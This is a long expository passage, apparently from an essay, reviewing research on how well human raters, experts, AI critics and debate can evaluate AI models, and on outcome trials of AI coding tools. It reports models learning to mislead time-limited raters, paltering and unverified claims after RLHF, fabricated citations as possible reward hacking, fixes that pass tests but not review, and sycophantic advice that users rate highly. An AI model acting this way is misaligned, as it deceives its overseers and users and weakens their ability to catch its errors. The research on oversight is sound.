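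Today's models can be far more persuasive than these two when persuasion is the aim. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for charity.

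Much of the AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI model to about human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A model can write a dozen factual claims in seconds, but a rater may need several minutes to check one.

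This doesn't show that such models mislead raters. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, the policy questions had no correct answers to check against, and accurate information can change minds too.

### Whether ordinary training misleads them

The experiment on people is much weaker evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. Its statistical tests suggest that other raters would also do worse with the same trained models. But each comparison used only one trained model, so the tests can't show that another company's training would produce similar models. The code result is more informative than the QuALITY ones because the main flaw in its reward was the one the team described. Developers sometimes reward programs for passing weak tests, and a model trained that way can learn to pass a rater's simple tests without solving the problem.

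Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading models in real products, but they think training on paid raters' judgments may work differently.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers in a shopping task got the top rating of five, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These counts don't measure whether people came to believe something false.

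*RLHS* (2025) tested two models with real participants in a shopping task. In each scenario, ten people used a model trained on immediate feedback, and ten used one trained on feedback that takes later outcomes into account. This comparison can show which kind of feedback serves people better, but not whether training made either model more misleading, because neither group used the model as it was before this training.

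*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models from before and after their developers' ordinary training. The models were given 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medicine, and an AI judge searched the web to check whether the works they cited existed. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% for base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and 56.7% for versions with further training.

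Asking for citations made the difference larger because it sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the three original base models. This effect differed between the two groups by 47.8 points, or 41.5 points after the study added three more models. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect. The effects of the two requests differed by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis but only 12.6 in the analysis planned beforehand.

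Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counts sources without checking them might do the same, but the study had no panel of human raters.

If models fabricate sources because they are rewarded for looking well sourced, further training should increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. This was one of the study's main predictions, and it failed. The study concludes that fabrication is "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, and so supplied citations on request even when they didn't know any. Further training also includes several stages, so the comparison can't show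 that human ratings caused the rise.

A model asked for a court case it doesn't know is in much the same position as one asked about a story after seeing only a tenth of it. Ordinary training is bound to include some questions like that, along with raters who can't check the answers, and the original team's setup is reasonably realistic for those questions. But such questions made up nearly nine-tenths of the QuALITY training, which seems unusual. How misleading ordinary training makes a model may depend on the share of these questions, and none of these studies varied it.

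Training can tolerate many wrong ratings. Wu corrupted increasing shares of the labels for several reward models and found that the reward signal halved only after between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. But accuracy on the usual test pairs hardly changed, so a company relying on that test could have missed the damage. Errors that raters share may do more harm than scattered ones.

In a stronger test of ordinary training, a company would give the language model and the reward model everything they need, train several copies with different random choices, and have people judge each copy's answers alongside the untrained model's. It would also need verdicts on about 390 wrong answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%. If the model is wrong only one time in ten, getting that many wrong answers takes nearly 4,000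 questions with known answers, and more if the company uses only the questions that both versions got wrong.

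## Giving raters more time, expertise and assistance

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to check an argument about a story that takes about fifteen minutes to read. A company that wants its raters to catch more wrong answers can give them more time, hire people who know the subject, or supply an AI assistant that points out possible faults.

### More time

Time helps most when a rater can look up the answer and understand what she finds. With ten more minutes, the rater in the invented case about lead could have read a water company's advice and rejected the long answer. At $15 an hour, those minutes would cost $2.50 per comparison, or $125,000 for 50,000 comparisons.

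In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online recruits check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. In the first round, they judged 75.1% of sentences correctly and finished about 25 an hour. In a later round, people from the same pool working without assistance reached 82.7%. The team attributes the gain to practice, but raters in that round averaged only about 13 sentences an hour, so working more slowly may explain some of it.

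Extra time helps raters less when they can't interpret what they find. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct. After that, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

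GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who had no further help ended up right on 74%, so after about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after the research than before. One participant reasoned that nothing had turned up "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". People did move towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research had some value. But a layperson who searches for a rule of evidence will find plenty of pages that seem to fit a wrong answer.

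### Experts

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, to write tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time.

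Two professionals agreed about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. That is about the same as the agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters, although the tasks and the measure differ. The main reason to hire experts is that they notice what laypeople miss, such as a necessary clause left out of a contract.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models. This limits the grader's value as a cheap substitute for professionals, because those are presumably the models OpenAI would most want to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own responses, and they still recommend human experts.

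The professionals also responded to appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Good layout helps a client, but a company that only sees the ranking can't tell which model's figures to trust.

This kind of grading is expensive. The team collected nine comparisons per task for each model. If a professional spends an hour on each comparison, grading one model takes nearly 2,000 hours and costs about $200,000 at $100 an hour.

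Some questions need even more specialised judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

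They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. An author who had spent months on the same question recognised this as a huge leap.

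An ordinary specialist might not have been so sure. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors found but listed them among many minor ones. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Another rejected every draft, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it was given only bad papers, so it might reject good ones too.

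The same limit applies to the human reviewers, who were not given a good AI-written paper to recognise. They also knew that an AI agent had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Because the experiment covered only two papers, it is better evidence that experts close to the topic can explain what is wrong with a paper than of how often they are right. Such experts are scarce, and each can judge only a narrow range of questions.

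### Critiques written by models

An AI assistant can read an answer first and list its possible faults. The rater then checks those claims, which is usually easier than finding the faults herself. If the assistant writes "lead is an element, so boiling can't break it down", she can confirm that in a minute.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a model help people find faults in summaries. People shown eight critiques reported about 50% more faults than those shown none, and took only a little longer.

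Some of the extra faults might have been false alarms that people accepted too readily. To check, the team had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted in each. Raters found the planted flaws 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the faults reported with assistance to be valid, and 73% of those reported without it. The raters had no time limit, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap, although their instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed.

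Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the team could check critiques against a list of known bugs. CriticGPT found substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

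CriticGPT also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who started from its critique found more of the serious problems than contractors working alone. They found no more than CriticGPT did by itself, but they raised fewer false alarms. They apparently helped mainly by deleting bad comments, which they did more often than adding new ones.

False alarms matter because most answers may be correct. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. In a batch of 100 answers, ten of them wrong, it flags eight wrong answers and 18 correct ones. A rater who accepts every critique will catch most of the errors but mark down more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

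The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person judged "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% leaves out answers in which CriticGPT found nothing wrong. If CriticGPT flagged half the answers and the rest were sound, the overall figure would be 12%. People may also have accepted some mistaken critiques. Still, the result suggests that a critic can help a company decide which approved answers to check again.

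A company that forbids raters from using AI on their own can still give them an assistant like this, because it knows what the assistant wrote and can test how raters respond to it.

### Debate

A critic reviews one answer, while in a debate two copies of a model argue for different answers and can attack each other's evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debating models had the story, but the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and up to three rounds of argument, in which a tool marked quotations that really appeared in the story.

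The team compared debate with a single adviser, a model that argued for an assigned answer while the judge questioned it. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges who saw a debate were right 89% of the time, almost as often as people in earlier research who had the text. The team also selected arguments for persuasiveness and tested them on AI judges. These AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, much like Wen and colleagues' raters after the model was trained. They became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the models got better at defending the true answer than the false one. A debater can also point out that its opponent has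 taken a quotation out of context, which a hurried rater might miss.

Trusting the single adviser would have given the right answer only half the time, so it was an easy method to beat. A company's assistant, by contrast, normally tries to give correct answers. An AI judge with the full story got about 92.5% of the questions right, so a person who accepted its answers would probably have done better than the people who judged debates. Accepting a model's answers doesn't work when the model argues for false ones, which is the case debate is meant for. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate had helped human judges more than a leading model did when it chose its own answer.

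Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions correctly, or 73% if they also read arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI assessments of a sentence, the raters did no better than without help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges, who were not experts in the topics. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with debate, while AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Debate may help less when judges already hold strong views, or when the evidence is harder to check than a quotation from a story.

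### When the assistant is wrong

An assistant can raise raters' overall accuracy and still make them worse at catching its mistakes. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance and measure it by comparing raters' accuracy with and without help on the items the assistant gets wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the assistant's verdict when it is right.

They varied what the assistant showed raters. When it gave its verdict, evidence and reasoning, raters did much better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged. When it gave only search results and selected quotations, raters improved on the sentences it had judged correctly and did no worse on the others. The quotations could still be useful when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

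Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of assistance with newer Sonnet and Gemini models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with known answers, including factual questions and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one version, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

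| Assistance | Change in accuracy when the model was right (percentage points) | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions from Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The first row shows results for individual raters on sentences where the assistant was unsure. The 2.5-point gain in that row could be due to chance. The other rows show results for the most common answer among three raters.

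With Sonnet's candidates, raters' accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because Sonnet was right on about two-thirds of the items and raters improved on those. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have approved Gemini as an assistant, although raters had become much less likely to correct its mistakes.

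Shi and colleagues tried to prevent deference by shuffling the candidates and hiding Sonnet's confidence. But when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting deception and 16% on one about values. Picking at random from three candidates would have been right a third of the time. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answers may have been more convincing, perhaps because Sonnet favored those answers.

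These figures compare raters with the models' separate answers to the same questions, and those answers didn't always match the advice on the screen. The team also cautions that the comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the changes. But we would expect this pattern if raters were deferring to the advice.

Telling people what to investigate may not be enough to prevent this. Half of Recchia and colleagues' 106 participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with guidance moved towards GPT-4's answer as much as the other group when that answer was wrong, and less when it was right. Experts who reviewed the guidance for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to point a layperson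 towards the truth.

Assistance can work well on narrower tasks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met particular requirements. With an assistant that cited the relevant passages, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. These reviewers could check the citations against the filing, whereas participants in Recchia and colleagues' study had to judge whether a legal rule applied.

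The best kind of help may also change as raters learn. Once raters in Jain and colleagues' study had gained experience, the evidence-only assistant no longer improved their accuracy, and an assistant that also showed its reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

### An assistant with the raters' blind spots

An assistant can't help raters notice a fault that it has learned to overlook too. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on examples from the same pool of people it later assisted. CriticGPT learned partly from contractors' rankings of its critiques. If contractors prefer confident critiques, or don't notice when a critique misses a factual error, training can pass those habits on to the critic. The planted bugs reduce this risk, because contractors ranking the critiques know at least one fault that a good critique should mention.

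Suppose raters working alone catch 50 of 100 flawed answers. A critic points out the flaws in 60 of the answers, and raters accept all of those critiques. Of the other 40 answers, raters would have caught 20 alone, but they catch only eight after reading a critique that misses the flaw. The total still rises from 50 to 68, so the critic seems successful.

The company then trains its model on these ratings, and the model learns to avoid the flaws the critic points out. If the remaining flaws are all ones the critic tends to miss, raters will catch 20% of them with its help and 50% without it. A critic that improved the first batch of ratings could therefore make later ones worse. McAleese and colleagues similarly worry that critics may introduce new, consistent biases. The best test would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, but they considered this too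 expensive.

A company can look for shared blind spots more cheaply by having raters and the assistant judge the same answers separately. Suppose raters miss 40 of every 100 flaws and the assistant misses 30. If their mistakes were independent, about 12 flaws would be missed by both. If 25 are missed by both, the assistant can point out at most 15 of the 40 that raters miss.

In recent tests, AI models' mistakes have overlapped more with each other's than with people's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and AI models could recognise synthetic legal evidence. Whether they were right on the same images correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of AI models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. Adding a person to one AI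 model may therefore help more than adding a second model.

Some of this overlap comes from items that are hard for everyone, so it doesn't prove a shared bias. To test for a shared preference for length, the company can give the assistant the same known-answer pairs it uses to check raters, including pairs where the longer answer is wrong.

Measuring deference requires a different test, in which the company plants errors in the assistant's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching videos checked an AI judge's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, disagreeing with 44% of them, and they also disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. But they seldom changed their own ratings to match an error. They revised their ratings on only 21% of the items with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 of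 312 ratings, were in the wrong direction.

The experts in that test rated the videos before they saw the AI judge's view. Recording a rater's own judgment first lets a company see how often the assistant changes it for the worse. This alone doesn't stop raters from deferring to the assistant. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study also gave an initial judgment, but still became more confident in wrong answers.

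The company should also compare assisted raters with people who simply accept the model's answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, she will score 82.5%, which is better than the model alone, without evaluating any of its arguments. Recchia and colleagues think this explains part of a 2022 result in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better on exam questions than either did alone. In those transcripts, people did best on questions where they didn't consult the model. As questions get harder, fewer people know any of the answers, so more of those using this strategy would accept every answer the model gives.

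Another option is to choose between the raters' judgment and an AI model's for each item. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict where it was confident and used the raters' majority verdict elsewhere. This method was correct on 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. When the raters had evidence from the assistant, the combined method was correct on 91.3%.

Shi and colleagues had less success across their wider range of tasks. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But the methods they tried averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone, even when the team counted only the best method for each setup. People often knew something the model didn't, but neither their confidence nor the model's was reliable enough to show when they did.

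## Measuring usefulness by what happens after the rating

Even an expert with plenty of time and a good assistant rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, so she can't see, for example, whether a tenant with lead pipes buys the right filter after reading it.

To find out, someone has to follow what users do next. Asking them again later helps, because by then they know more, but each user sees only one version of events. A tenant who followed the new model's advice doesn't know what he would have done after reading the old model's. The company wants to know the difference

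$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{new model}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{old model}],$$

where $Y$ is an outcome, such as whether the tenant has a certified filter a month later, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users. If the company decides at random which model each user gets, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, so the gap between their average outcomes is a fair estimate of $\Delta$.

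### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Programming suits this kind of test because programmers can list their tasks in advance and record when they finish them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools saved time for 16 experienced developers. The team worked at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average.

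Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

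The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A company that had asked them to rate the tool after weeks of use would have concluded that it saved them a fifth of their time.

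The developers may have noticed a real benefit other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a developer could reasonably prefer a tool that makes the day slightly longer but less tiring.

Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI, because AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the work done. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take. A company that measured output by lines of code would have recorded a large gain in the same trial.

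The result comes from only 16 developers who knew their projects very well, and the team found evidence that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown. Developers working on a small new project or unfamiliar code might have saved time even with those tools.

### Why the repeat trial was inconclusive

The 19% figure is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a new study with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), suggest that AI saved time. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

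METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

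Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on four tasks in ten and by 5% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 27%. If the developers leave the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering a design that assigns each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of the developers who rely on AI from taking part.

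Comparing a new model with its predecessor is easier for an AI company because nobody has to give up AI, but the effect it is trying to detect will usually be much smaller.

### Code that passes its tests

Test scores can miss usefulness in the same way as quick ratings. The tests in SWE-bench Verified sometimes reject correct fixes, and they also pass fixes that a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts, wouldn't want. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 fixes written by AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They said they would accept 68% of the human fixes.

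METR used the 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. If the maintainers would accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected fixes were just untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

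This doesn't mean that half of those fixes were useless. Each model got a single attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again. METR also expects better instructions would prevent many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' verdicts were also noisy, since they rejected almost a third of the fixes their projects had once accepted.

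METR also found that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, by about 9.6 percentage points a year. If that is right, a company that relies on test scores will overestimate its progress as well as its current level. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that led the field when they were released.

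A maintainer's decision is a closer measure of usefulness than a test result, because she will have to maintain the code. But she decides before users have run the code, and in this study her decision was hypothetical. She may reject an untidy fix that would have solved a user's problem today, and she may be right to if it would create a week of work for her next year.

### More code and about as much use

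Companies that can't run a trial often have years of records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues review before merging it into the product. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

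Records like these make it hard to tell how much of the rise came from AI. The developers who adopted the tools early had already been submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing adopters with everyone else would therefore count that earlier difference as an effect of AI. This is confounding, where something other than the tool affects both who uses it and how well they do.

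He and colleagues instead compared each developer with that person's own earlier record and with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two other methods, which estimate the average effect since adoption, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

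The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose more than the total did, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional bug fixes are a better sign if they repaired old faults than if they repaired faults AI had written a month earlier, and the team couldn't tell which had happened.

The usual signs of quality barely moved. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person dropped from about 39% to 21%. Weaker review makes the merge rate hard to interpret. It should also have let more faults through, so the lack of a rise in undone changes is somewhat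 reassuring, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet. The team concludes that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but says its checks don't show the value of the added code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work closer to the user. They combined Microsoft's data on who used AI tools with public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their estimates add up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

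| What they counted | Level after adopting the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The same developers therefore became either 17 times as productive or 30% more productive, depending on the row. Commits, which Demirer and colleagues use as their main measure of coding activity, rose 180%, six times the increase in releases.

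They explain the pattern by the human work that remains. Suppose that output depends equally on AI-assisted coding $a$ and on human work $h$ such as reviewing, both starting at 1:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}a^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of −3 matches their estimate of how poorly one kind of work substitutes for the other, while the equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling $a$ raises output by 21%, and making it infinite raises output by only 26%, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

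The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or the number of ratings, hasn't risen in any of them. A larger share of new apps now fails to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

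Demirer and colleagues did not assign tools at random either. Developers may adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway. To check for this, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of a 180% rise.

### Advice and its consequences

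Programmers at least find out when code fails to run, but people who ask for advice may never learn that it was bad, or may learn only after rating it highly.

*RLHS* trains the model on ratings given after the evaluator has seen a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the model's advice. Suppose a shopper asks whether a camera can survive rain, and the model guesses yes, the answer he hopes for. He might give that answer five stars immediately, but probably only one after seeing the camera fail on a simulated wet weekend, so training would no longer reward the guess. Across three advisory tasks, training on these later ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate ones, and users stayed satisfied.

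The method works only as far as the simulation is accurate. If the simulator contains the same mistake about boiling, it will show a healthy family drinking safe water, and the evaluator will approve the wrong answer with more confidence than before. According to the paper, a simple simulation may also miss consequences that unfold over many steps. A developer can take the facts about the camera from the manufacturer's specifications, but no such list exists for someone deciding whether to leave a job.

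Raters' immediate preference for agreement also shows up in what users intend to do later. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people considered a conflict with someone else and got advice from either a sycophantic AI model or one that didn't flatter them. The sycophantic advice left people less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated its quality higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain why people were less willing to repair the conflict.

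Those results are about intentions, and some people are right not to apologise. But the experiment gives a reason not to treat repeat visits as proof of usefulness, because a company that tracked ratings, trust and return visits would have found all three higher for the flattering model.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could weaken the user's judgment. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed a firm moral verdict on someone after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote whole personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to weaken the user's judgment, though the rate was considerably higher for topics such as relationships. Users gave higher approval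 ratings to conversations where this potential was greater.

The team judged potential from the text and didn't follow what happened to the users. The link with approval could also be innocent, since someone in distress may lean heavily on the model and be grateful for real help. Still, a company can't rely on low ratings to reveal these conversations. The severe ones are so rare that they would hardly change an average rating even if users disliked them.

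### The cost of an outcome test

A company that wants to compare two models by outcomes needs many more tasks than it would need ratings. Suppose that users of the old model complete 60% of their tasks and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of tasks needed for each model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

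where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. This gives about 1,470 tasks per model, or 2,940 in all. Detecting that raters prefer the new model 55% of the time takes only about 780 comparisons. A comparison includes both models' answers and tests one figure against a fixed 50%, while the outcome test has to estimate two separate success rates, each with its own noise.

| What the company wants to detect | Number needed |
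|---|---|
| Raters prefer the new model 55% of the time | 780 comparisons |
| Task success rises from 60% to 65% | 1,470 tasks per model |
| Task success rises from 60% to 62% | 9,300 tasks per model |
| A rare harm rises from 1 to 2 in 1,000 conversations | 23,500 conversations per model |

The cost per item differs even more. At five minutes each and $15 an hour, a comparison costs $1.25, and all 780 cost just under $1,000. If a task takes two hours, as in METR's first trial, and people earn $50 an hour, as in its second, each task costs $100, and all 2,940 cost $294,000.

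A company can test fewer tasks if the models work alone and an automatic check can establish success, because both models can then attempt the same tasks. Suppose that on 10% of tasks only the new model succeeds, and on 5% only the old one does. The rise is still five percentage points, but about 470 tasks are enough to detect it, because tasks where both models succeed or both fail no longer add noise. This method doesn't work when a person uses the models, because a developer who has fixed a bug with one already knows the answer when she starts again with the other.

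The company can also randomly assign real users to one model or the other and compare the outcomes. They are doing their tasks anyway, so the company doesn't have to pay them. Each user should keep the same model throughout, since someone who switches may carry habits from one to the other. But tasks from the same person resemble each other, so they provide less information than tasks from different people. If each user contributes 15 tasks whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the company needs 2.4 times as many tasks, or about 3,500 per model.

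A company can easily observe outcomes for real users only when those outcomes show up on its own systems. A coding tool can record whether the tests pass and whether the developer keeps the code. A chatbot company sees a tenant's question about lead but not what happens after the tenant reads the answer.

### Waiting for results and choosing an outcome

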